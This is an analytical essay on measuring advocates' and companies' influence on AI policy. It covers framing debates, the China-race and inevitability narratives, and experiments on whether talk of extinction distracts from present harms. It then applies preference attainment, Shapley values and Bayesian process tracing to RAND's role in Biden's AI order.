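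These dates show that officials adopted vocabulary researchers and companies were already using, but not that it changed what officials thought. Ministers may already have been worried about the newest models and welcomed a name for them. In the same months, EU negotiators were hearing from many of the same companies but wrote a law about "general-purpose" models with "systemic risk".

Safety advocates gain from the phrase because it points to the models they fear. The companies gain standing as the only ones with experience building those models. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees worried that policymakers defer to the technical or social status of people in the industry. But frontier companies also bear most of the regulatory duties, and the interviews suggest that the industry would have preferred policy to focus on something else. According to Wei and colleagues,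 companies pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, and interviewees described attempts to raise the EU's compute threshold so that it covered fewer models.

One AI ethics researcher told Wei that companies had drawn attention to text and image generation, so that policing, military use and surveillance went unnoticed. When someone raised those uses, the researcher said, companies replied that they weren't involved. The complaint fits the narrower idea that developers want to be responsible for the model and leave customers responsible for how they use it. It doesn't fit the idea that "frontier AI" is simply the companies' invention, because advocates and some of the companies popularized the phrase together, for different reasons.

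### The race with China

Company representatives regularly tell American policymakers that rules on general-purpose AI would make the country lose an "AI arms race" with China, according to Wei and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues ranked a "national interest" story, which includes warnings about falling behind in "the AI race", third among the justifications they found in the news articles.

The companies had help from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired. Its final report in 2021 warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the age of AI. Schmidt's AI investments support the critics' suspicion, but Congress had asked for the review, and American officials had seen China as a rival in trade and weapons long before that view was useful to any AI company.

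People who worry about catastrophe have also invoked the race with China. Hinton gave it as his reason for not supporting a pause, and Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the limits on selling advanced chips to China more important. Lobbyists use the race to argue against rules for American companies, and some safety advocates use it to argue for rules that hold back Chinese ones. Both arguments are a problem for anyone who wants the two countries to slow down together.

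Whether lobbyists exercise power over officials by telling them about a race with China depends largely on whether the story is true. Chinese developers were close behind American ones by early 2025, and telling an official so is not in itself an exercise of power, even if it changes what the official wants. The argument becomes doubtful when the official concludes that any duty on American developers helps China. Even in a race, whether a duty as small as filing a quarterly report would have slowed anyone down depends on how much money and staff it would have required.

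Lukes's fourth step would require a comparison here, such as between what officials said about AI and China before and after they began meeting companies, or between officials who had many such meetings and officials who had few. Neither the interviews nor the news articles allow such a comparison.

### Inevitability

Policymakers who believe advanced AI is inevitable have little reason to consider proposals to prevent it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that three opposed groups all present AI's path as fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. The paper examines one text from each group. For people who fear extinction, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. For those who want to speed AI up, it uses a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, the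 investor who later helped fund Leading the Future. For critics of AI's present harms, it uses the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

Their own readings of the texts don't support the claim very well. MIRI wants countries to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and asks for an "off switch", which would make no sense if nobody could stop the technology. It thinks the result of building a superintelligence with current methods is nearly certain, not that one will be built. DAIR, on their account, "do not imagine AI as an inevitable or singular endpoint" and wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. Even Andreessen treats regulators as an enemy who could bring progress to a standstill, and he would have had less reason to write a manifesto if he thought progress was inevitable. One text per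 group is also thin evidence for conclusions about whole movements.

Better evidence comes from a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite. It examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and used this as a reason for the state to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach think such a belief reinforces itself, because money already spent has to earn a return and promises already made have to come true.

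Four governments with such different politics are unlikely to have taken the idea from one lobby. The documents predate ChatGPT, so the campaigns of 2023 can't explain them. The belief benefits many groups, including companies seeking investment and ministries seeking budgets. Some safety advocates have shared it, as Grace complained in 2022, and it gave them a reason to work on making AI safe instead of asking for less AI. Under Dowding's distinction, much of this influence may be unintended.

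### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known accusation of this kind is against safety advocates. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which described stories about existential risk as fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

Supporters of the accusation make three arguments. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another's choices about where to direct it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' time. The editors of Nature added that such talk suits technology companies, which would rather discuss future machines than their current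 products. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Meta had its own reasons to dislike rules on large models, so his warning shows that companies can use the accusation too.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the accusation that extinction talk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, making technology executives more prominent, and encouraging companies to frame public discussion around the future. For each of these effects, a critic has to show that it happens, that extinction talk caused it, and that it leaves less attention for present harms. The paper finds the causal steps weak and notes that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that executives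 who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well be a distraction, though they can do this without mentioning extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies,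 they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

| Effect of reading the extinction headlines on participants' ratings | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
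| Impact of immediate harms, if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the asterisks mark effects that stayed statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harm. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

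The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which is the largest effect in the table and is what the accusation predicts. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). It didn't recur in June, when the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among the June participants. But those participants were all American and rated every statement. In May, half were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The results therefore don't rule out a distraction effect among British readers.

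*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog essay, goes further than the data when it concludes from this research that the claim of distraction is simply false. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes more carefully says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments support that claim. But five headlines are far less exposure than a year of news, and the participants gave their ratings in the same online survey.

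People can also rate every danger at nine out of ten, because a high rating doesn't require them to give anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, therefore accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it does not settle what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention. In support of the concern about distraction, the review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

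Campaigners' own research suggests that extinction never held the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction talk can hardly have crowded out the public's other worries about AI. However, a group that fears catastrophe could talk about jobs because that message tests better, much as the super PACs ran advertisements about immigration. Its audience would then be supporting a campaign without having heard its main aim.

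Money and attention are harder to measure outside the laboratory. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher, who disclosed working closer to the safety side of the argument, compared several indicators before and after that spring's warnings about extinction. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" had risen. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before the warnings.

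Grants to groups that work on present harms had not fallen either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. On 1 November 2023, the day of Kamala Harris's speech in London, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work but gave no timetable. Critics of both the companies and the safety advocates therefore have funders too. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, also supports the Dublin laboratory where Birhane works.

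These figures count against the most alarming version of the accusation, in which critics of present harms lost their audience and their income. They can't rule out a milder version, in which interest in biased software rose less than it would have without the talk of extinction, because ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent. The search model assumes that nothing unmeasured pushed both kinds of search up or down, but a busy week of AI news could easily have done so. The grants come from two foundations that already cared about present harms, and foundations take months to change what they fund. The comparison also leaves out what safety groups received, so it can't show whether the critics' share of funding was shrinking.

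Buolamwini's argument about legislators is mainly about officials' time, which none of this evidence covers. A citizen can worry about both extinction and unfair hiring, but a minister who spends an hour with the head of an AI company cannot spend that hour with a trade union. Some official work can address everyone's concerns. Biden's order, which Buolamwini called "quite comprehensive", dealt with fraud, privacy, discrimination and displaced workers as well as training runs. But time at a two-day summit is limited, and so are the places for bills in the legislative calendar.

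Researchers could use published legislative records to count committee hearings on biased software, surveillance and workplace AI before and after spring 2023, and see whether these hearings grew more slowly than hearings on frontier models. They could also compare countries where politicians took up the extinction warnings with countries where politicians mostly ignored them, to help separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. A surge in total AI hearings would still make the counts harder to interpret, because a committee may have held more hearings on every subject and given each less thought.

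## What it means to credit an advocate

Suppose a count showed that legislative committees held more hearings on frontier models in 2023 and fewer on hiring software. A foundation might credit its grantees with influencing the legislature, and a critic might accuse them of it. Both statements would be vague, because "they influenced it" can mean at least five different things, and each depends on a guess about what would have happened without the advocates.

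### Five claims in one verb

| Claim | What would have happened without the advocate | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked the question at all | They would never have considered it | A senator who had never heard of training compute asks a witness about it |
| Officials asked it sooner | They would have asked it later | A reporting duty arrives in 2023 instead of 2026 |
| The answer took this form | They would have answered differently | A law uses a FLOP figure instead of a test of ability |
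| A rival question lost its place | They would have spent the time on the rival | A hearing on frontier models replaces one on hiring software |
| The advocate wanted what happened anyway | Exactly the same thing | A nonprofit endorses a duty that ministers have already settled on |

The last row describes no influence, though people in that position often claim credit. The other four kinds of influence can occur separately. Officials would probably have asked about powerful AI after ChatGPT even if no safety group had existed. A group that could trace the figure of 10²⁶ to its own paper would therefore have a good claim to credit for the form of the answer, but not for raising the question.

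*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) discusses a case in which people may have confused these claims. A forum of oil companies opposed a European fund to compensate for oil spills. The EU did not set one up, and the forum managed to push decisions to international bodies. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group which achieves its aims should count as highly influential. The forum may have had great influence on how policymakers handled compensation but little on whether they took up the issue.

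An advocate who claims to have made something happen sooner may also be claiming to have made it happen at all. Trump revoked Biden's order just under fifteen months after Biden signed it. If the drafting had taken fifteen months longer, Biden would have left office first. Someone who only sped up the drafting might therefore have been essential to the order, though the revocation also limits how much credit they can take.

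The claim that advocates displaced another subject is the hardest to support, because it depends on two guesses. One is that the advocates won the hearing for their own subject. The other is that the committee would otherwise have held a hearing on the rival subject, such as cryptocurrency.

### Lucky or powerful

In a 1980 article, the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and *decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you try. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. So if Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

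The duty to report red-team results in Biden's order is a useful test case because large developers had little reason to oppose it. Their July 2023 commitments already covered much the same tests, and some of them had publicly backed a compute threshold. Saying they favoured the clause may slightly overstate their support, since promising to run tests is different from asking for a legal duty to report the results.

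Most researchers would now study a case like this by *preference attainment*, which judges a group's influence by how close the outcome is to what the group wanted. According to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models*, this method has come to dominate the field. A scale for this case might run from 0 (no rule for developers) through 4 (a duty to report) to 10 (a licence required before training a model). The government adopts the duty to report, so the outcome is 4.

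| Party | Position it wants | Distance from the law | Gain compared with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that favours reporting | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Developer that wants almost no rules | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Advocate of licences | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The advocate of licences ended up furthest from her goal, but she gained 4 points from the law, because without it she would have been 10 points away instead of 6. The developer that wanted almost no rules lost 2. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success change when researchers account for the *reversion point*, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything.

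Both columns measure success rather than influence. If the advocate had closed her office in January 2023 and the law had still come out at 4, her scores would be the same. Treating the scores as influence therefore favours groups that agree with somebody stronger. A nonprofit that wants exactly what the developers want gets a perfect score even if officials were listening only to the developers, while one that wins a small concession against every developer's wishes gets a poor score. Dür gives the same warning about groups that have public opinion on their side, as safety advocates did in the Gallup poll.

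Dahl and two colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl points out that a senator could top the list by guessing what the majority would do and voting with it. He called this the problem of the chameleon. In AI policy, a chameleon would be a group that endorses a bill once it is sure to pass.

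Researchers can sometimes separate luck from influence if they know the other players' positions and the voting rules. Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, compared what the European Parliament wanted with what it got, and used models of EU lawmaking to assess how much of its success came from other institutions wanting similar things. They found that Parliament was rather influential under co-decision, the procedure in which it and the member governments must agree, and that some of its other successes were luck. Nobody has a comparable model of the White House in 2023, when no formal rule gave the outside groups a vote.

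Dowding extended Barry's idea by arguing that some groups have *systematic luck*, meaning they regularly get what they want without acting, because of how society works. He warned against the "blame fallacy" of assuming that when some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defends the idea of systematic luck against Barry.

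Lukes and Haglund object that "luck" explains nothing here. If business gets its way year after year, they argue, we should ask how it came to be in that position, and the answer will include political choices that could have gone otherwise. They also see no reason to call it chance that business owners constrain politicians simply by investing or not investing, as Lindblom had argued. But they accept that researchers must show power rather than assume it.

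*Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. The study calls this a form of structural power, while Dowding could call it systematic luck. Neither reading is secure, because the survey recorded the leaders' own impressions.

A better way to tell luck from power is to see what happens when a group meets resistance. Dowding suggests that a merely lucky group will be unable to respond when somebody challenges its interests. Large AI companies were on the winning side when the governor vetoed SB 1047, which is at least consistent with power, but several were on the losing side when the Senate dropped the moratorium on state laws. The alliance against the moratorium was so broad that the safety advocates in it may have been partly lucky too.

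### Taking one group away

*But-for influence* is influence without which the outcome would not have happened. To test for it, an analyst imagines the same events without the advocate, who scores 0 if the outcome would still have happened and 1 if it would not. The test works well when one group acts alone.

Now suppose that a nonprofit, a developer and a university centre all recommend a reporting duty, and that an official will adopt it if any two of them do. Without the nonprofit, two recommendations remain and the official still adopts the duty, so the nonprofit scores 1 − 1 = 0. The developer and the university centre also score 0 by the same calculation. None of the three gets credit, even though the duty would not exist if all of them had kept quiet.

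The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this result. If the groups arrive one at a time, the group whose arrival decides the outcome gets the credit. A group's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Three groups can arrive in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. The second arrival always decides the outcome, and each group comes second in 2 of the 6 orders, so each gets 2 ÷ 6, or one third, of the credit.

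The official's requirements change both sums.

| What the official requires | But-for scores of nonprofit, developer, university centre | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The developer and either of the others | 0, 1, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

If the official needs all three, each group can truthfully tell its donors that the duty would have failed without it, so together they claim credit for three duties when there was only one. Sempere (2019) gives a similar example with money in *Shapley values*, a blog essay that recommends the method to charities. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Each can claim all 15, for a total of 30. The Shapley value gives them 7.5 each.

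The third row resembles a safety duty that officials would adopt only with the developers' agreement. The developer decides the outcome in 4 of the 6 possible orders of arrival, those in which it doesn't arrive first. The nonprofit would get a perfect score on preference attainment, 0 on the but-for test and one sixth on the Shapley value. If the real order came about like this, safety advocates deserve some credit, but much less than the developers.

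As the table shows, the Shapley value gives each group a third of the credit whether the official needed all three groups or any two, even though each group was indispensable in the first case and none was in the second. Reporting both scores solves this problem.

The answers also depend on who counts as a party. When the official needs any two recommendations, nothing happens unless she acts too. If she counts as a fourth party, her Shapley value is one half and each group's is one sixth. Suppose instead that she isn't counted, but the nonprofit and the university centre share a funder and a critic treats them as one network. The network supplies two recommendations, so it can bring about the duty alone. Counted separately, its members each have a but-for score of 0 and a combined Shapley value of two thirds. Counted as one party, the network scores 1 on both measures. A critic of Open Philanthropy's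 network and a defender of one of its grantees could therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite answers. The critic's grouping is fair only if the members would have acted together, for example because the funder could have told them both to stop.

Real cases usually have many parties. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) observe that "Lobbyists rarely lobby alone" and find that policymakers in Washington respond to the overall line-up on an issue, not to the resources of individual groups.

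Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, explains why reasonable definitions of power disagree so much. In his example, three people have an equal chance to affect an outcome but none can affect the others. An index based on the Shapley value gives each of them one third of the power, while Dahl's definition, which concerns power over other people, gives them all zero. Riker traces the difference to two ideas of cause. One is a recipe for getting a result, and the other is a full explanation of why the result occurred. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant needs the recipe, so for its purposes a but-for score of zero may be the right answer. A historian asking why the duty exists needs the full explanation, which that score doesn't provide.

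### Changing the odds

Advocates rarely know that an official needs exactly two recommendations. Usually they can only hope to make a result more likely. Suppose a reporting duty would have come with probability 0.6 without the advocate and 0.8 with her. Her influence is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Dahl used the same figures in 1957 for the chance that two thirds of Democratic senators would back federal aid to schools. He supposed that Lyndon Johnson, their leader, could raise it from 0.6 to 0.8, while Dahl's own efforts would leave it at 0.6. In Barry's terms, the advocate has luck of 0.6 and decisiveness of 0.2.

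The 0.2 measures her influence before the result was known. If the duty is now law, the chance that it depended on her is a little higher, at one in four. Out of 100 such episodes in which she took part, 80 would end with a duty, and 60 of those duties would have passed without her. She made the difference in the other 20, provided that her efforts never stopped a duty that would otherwise have passed. If the duty failed, her influence was still 0.2.

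Influence can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would have stayed at home, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. An advocate whose support makes officials suspicious could lower the chance of a duty from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives a score of −0.1.

Shapley's method can divide credit for a change in probability between two advocates. Suppose either alone would raise the chance from 0.6 to 0.8, and both together would raise it to 0.9. Each adds 0.2 if she comes first and 0.1 if she comes second, so each gets the average, 0.15. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.3. Under the but-for method, each would get only 0.1, and a third of the rise would go uncredited.

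Dahl's original measure compares acting with doing nothing, so it misses the influence of a company that has no need to act. Baldwin notes that in 1976 Dahl changed his definition to start from what an actor prefers, following his student Jack Nagel, partly to allow for anticipated reactions. Suppose the duty has a probability of 0.8 if the developers favour it and 0.3 if they oppose it, and officials can guess their view without a meeting. Lobbying then adds nothing, but the developers' preference makes a difference of 0.5. Counting that difference as influence partly answers Lukes and Haglund's objection, since someone relying on a record of meetings would put it down to luck.

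### Blame by the same rule

An opponent who accuses a group of secretly controlling a policy makes the same kind of claim as a group that boasts of a win. Lukes and Haglund note that Dowding's "blame fallacy" should be called the "responsibility fallacy", because people can wrongly assign credit as well as blame.

Cruz's charge that Biden's order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations is a preference attainment score. If RAND had made the same claim to its donors, a careful donor would have asked how many of the six the White House was going to adopt anyway, and Cruz's readers should ask that too. RAND's admission that it helped with drafting is evidence of involvement, which the score lacks, but it doesn't show how the order would have read without that help.

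Interest groups have reasons to misrepresent their own influence and their rivals'. According to Dür, groups inflate their influence to impress their members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. They may also inflate a rival's influence to provoke a backlash. Campaign groups complain that business dominates European trade policy, while business lobbyists complain about the power of campaign groups. Similarly, an AI company and a safety group may each call the other all-powerful to raise money.

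The but-for test can also assign too little responsibility. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and publish a dangerous AI model, when one copy is enough to do all the harm. Because the harm would have happened without any one of them, the test gives each person a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each person a tenth of the harm. Similarly, if five companies object to a bill and any one objection would have been enough to make the governor veto it, each company bears a fifth of the responsibility, even though the veto would have happened without it.

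Critics of AI policy sometimes charge both that safety advocates imposed a rule on government and that the big companies wanted the rule and would have obtained it anyway. Both charges can be partly true, but stronger evidence for the second weakens the first. If the companies had a 0.9 chance of getting the rule without help, the advocates can have raised that chance by at most 0.1. A complaint that somebody concealed a donor or a draft is separate, because it doesn't depend on whether the concealment worked.

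### Are the numbers invented?

The figures of 0.6 and 0.8 are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because that would require running 2023 again without RAND. Even exact probabilities would not settle how much credit each party deserves. *Shapley values an introductory example* states that there is no mathematically correct way to assign credit. Riker describes a three-member committee in which one member is indispensable but needs either of the other two, like the developer in the table above. The usual method gives that member two thirds of the power, while a reasonable alternative that Riker constructs gives three sevenths.

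Shapley's method also needs more information than anyone has, because it requires a guess about what every possible combination of groups would have achieved. Three groups have 8 combinations, including the one in which all stay silent, and ten have 1,024. It treats every order of arrival as equally likely. Sempere, who is enthusiastic about the method, asks himself whether he is bean counting and says he has no good answer.

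Dahl ended his article with a dialogue about this objection. A practical researcher says that the observations Dahl's definition needs will hardly ever exist, and proposes dropping the idea of power. A theorist replies that the definition still helps researchers see how their available measures are defective. The theorist has the better argument, at least for AI policy, because anyone who has seen the calculation can ask for the 0.6 that preference attainment leaves out.

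Some conclusions hold whatever the exact figures are. Shares of the credit for one duty can't add up to more than the whole, so if three groups each claim all of it, at least two are overstating their share. An advocate's influence can't exceed the chance that the policy would otherwise have failed. If two people put that chance at 0.4 and 0.1, they know they disagree about how officials would have behaved without the advocate, and they can look for evidence on that.

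The limit on an advocate's influence can help a researcher decide which drafts to study, even without figures. The order's list of red-team subjects closely followed the companies' promises, so outsiders probably had little room to change it. The promises did not cover the reporting of large computing clusters, so RAND could deserve more credit or blame for that clause. Its drafts of the clause would therefore be more informative than its drafts on testing.

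## Testing a claim of hidden influence

RAND's drafts would help a reader only if she had first worked out how their contents should differ depending on whether RAND changed the order or merely worded what officials had already chosen. Political scientists call this method *process tracing*. A researcher takes a causal claim about one case and looks for the evidence that should exist under each rival explanation. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story, since a detective also has to explain an event that happened only once.

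### Four tests

Collier distinguishes four tests by asking whether a claim must be false if a clue is missing, and whether it must be true if the clue is found. The invented examples in the table all concern the claim that a nonprofit persuaded a ministry to make developers report large training runs.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The nonprofit's director met the responsible official a month before the ministry announced the duty |
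| Hoop | Still possible | False | The nonprofit sent its proposal before the ministry first drafted the duty |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | The official told a colleague by email that the idea had not occurred to her until she read the nonprofit's memo |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | False | A complete set of dated drafts has no such duty until the day after the memo arrived, and the file contains no similar proposal from anyone else |

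Hoop tests are especially useful in practice because dates are easy to find. The claim that the extinction statement caused the Senate hearing fails one, because the hearing came first. People often treat a claim that has passed a hoop test as proven, which is roughly what Cruz did when he matched Alstott's testimony to Biden's order. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a missing smoking gun as proof that there was no influence, since most officials never write an email like the one in the table, whoever gave them the idea.

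Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can belong to different tests depending on what else the researcher knows. A meeting with a nonprofit is weak evidence of influence if the official saw forty groups that month, and much stronger if she saw only that one. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who assess programmes, adds that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice. Nobody has yet published such evidence about AI policy.

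### The RAND claim in numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think the four categories are unnecessary because a clue can support a claim to any degree. They would estimate how likely the clue is if the claim is true and how likely it is if a rival is true, then divide the first by the second to get the *likelihood ratio*. Under Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies the old odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds.

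One example is the claim that the reporting clause in Biden's order would not have existed without RAND. The numbers below illustrate the method and are not estimates of what happened.

1. Start with a probability of 0.3. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.
2. Suppose that RAND's drafts come to light and their text matches the clause, and that such a match is four times likelier if the claim is true. The odds become 0.43 × 4, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 0.63.
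3. Then take account of the companies' July 2023 commitments to similar steps. They gave officials another route to the same clause, so suppose they are half as likely if the claim is true. The odds fall to about 0.86, which is a probability of about 0.46.

Taking the evidence in the other order gives 0.18 after the commitments and the same 0.46 at the end, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs.

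| Change to the example | Starting probability | Ratio for matching text | Ratio for company commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| A sceptic's starting point | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| An even start | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A looser match | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A match in stock phrases that anyone would use | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| The companies had promised nothing similar | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.63 |

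Two of these rows describe the real dispute better than the original example does. Alstott's testimony should have a ratio near 1 because its wording is different. The commitments did not cover computing clusters, so they shouldn't lower the estimate for that clause.

Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of four is about 6 decibels, which they call "salient, but not decisive". The commitments subtract 3 decibels, leaving 3, roughly the smallest change in loudness that a listener notices. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence. If a clue that strong replaced the matching text, the sceptic who started at 0.1 would end at 0.98 and the person who started at 0.5 would end at 0.998, so their initial disagreement would hardly matter.

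The example compares the claim only with its denial, which is a worse problem than its uncertain inputs. Fairfield and Charman warn against this because a claim can be false in many ways. They imagine a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove would be surprising if a stranger had killed the victim, but not if the suspect's bitter former spouse had done it and wanted to frame him.

The RAND case has a rival explanation of the second kind, that RAND may simply have helped the administration draft its own priorities. Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher who rejected that account, complaining to Politico that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions". Matching text cannot distinguish the two roles, because RAND's words would appear in the order either way. Suppose a match has a probability of 0.8 if RAND drafted the clause in either role, and 0.05 if it did not.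 As before, the July commitments are half as likely if RAND was needed.

| Explanation | Start | After matching text | After company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause would not have existed without RAND | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Officials had already chosen the clause, and RAND worded it | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| RAND had no part in the clause | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The match now almost rules out the possibility that RAND was uninvolved, but it doesn't change the probability that RAND influenced the decision. The ratio of four in the simpler version assumes that officials seldom ask a think tank to write up a decision they have already made, whereas RAND says officials asked for this sort of help all the time. Better evidence would be the date the clause first appeared in the officials' own papers, or a message asking RAND for a draft and describing what it should contain.

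Even three explanations may be too few. In a note he added in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. For example, RAND and the companies could both have pushed officials towards the clause. Fairfield and Charman would handle this by adding mixed explanations, such as "mostly RAND" and "both about equally", but researchers would then have to say how the evidence for "mostly" would differ from the evidence for "equally".

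They admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Other scholars have questioned whether the method is worth the effort, and Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) replied with a much more positive view in *Understanding Bayesianism*. The best defence may be the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark, reported by Bennett (2022) in *A Seminal Achievement*, that the method makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway. In the RAND dispute, it shifts the argument to how often the White House asks outsiders to draft things it has already decided, which researchers could investigate by looking at other executive orders.

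### The same tests on 10²⁶

The claim that the White House took its threshold from *Frontier AI Regulation* fails a hoop test if the paper's July 2023 text did not already contain the figure, 10²⁶. Even if it did, the match between the paper and the order is weak evidence. Drafters who copied the paper would certainly have written 10²⁶, while drafters who had never seen it but wanted a round number would have chosen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If they were equally likely to choose either, the match is twice as likely if the drafters copied the paper, which raises a prior probability of 0.3 to about 0.46.

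Unusual details are better evidence of copying than round numbers. The order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and its separate figure for biological models are both unusual. An earlier document with that phrase and both the general and biological figures would be nearly conclusive evidence of where the wording came from. But it would not show that the order would have had no threshold without that document, because the drafters could have chosen another number.

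### Which way each source errs

Text comparison favours people who publish. Alstott testified in public, so anyone can compare his words with the order. A company that briefed the same officials with slides may have left nothing to compare, and a search for matching phrases would then point to the think tank even if the slides had mattered more. The method also misses influence because government lawyers rewrite what outsiders send them.

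Released records are good evidence of jobs, payments and meetings, but poor evidence of ideas. The Washington Examiner headlined its story "Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy". The documents show who hired Ben Buchanan and who paid him, and the newspaper inferred that the nonprofit "shaped" policy. The findings also depend on whose records people request, so a journalist who asks only about one think tank's former staff will find only that think tank's connections.

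Counts of meetings share this weakness, though they at least cover both sides. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. That is strong evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show whether officials learned more from industry than from civil society.

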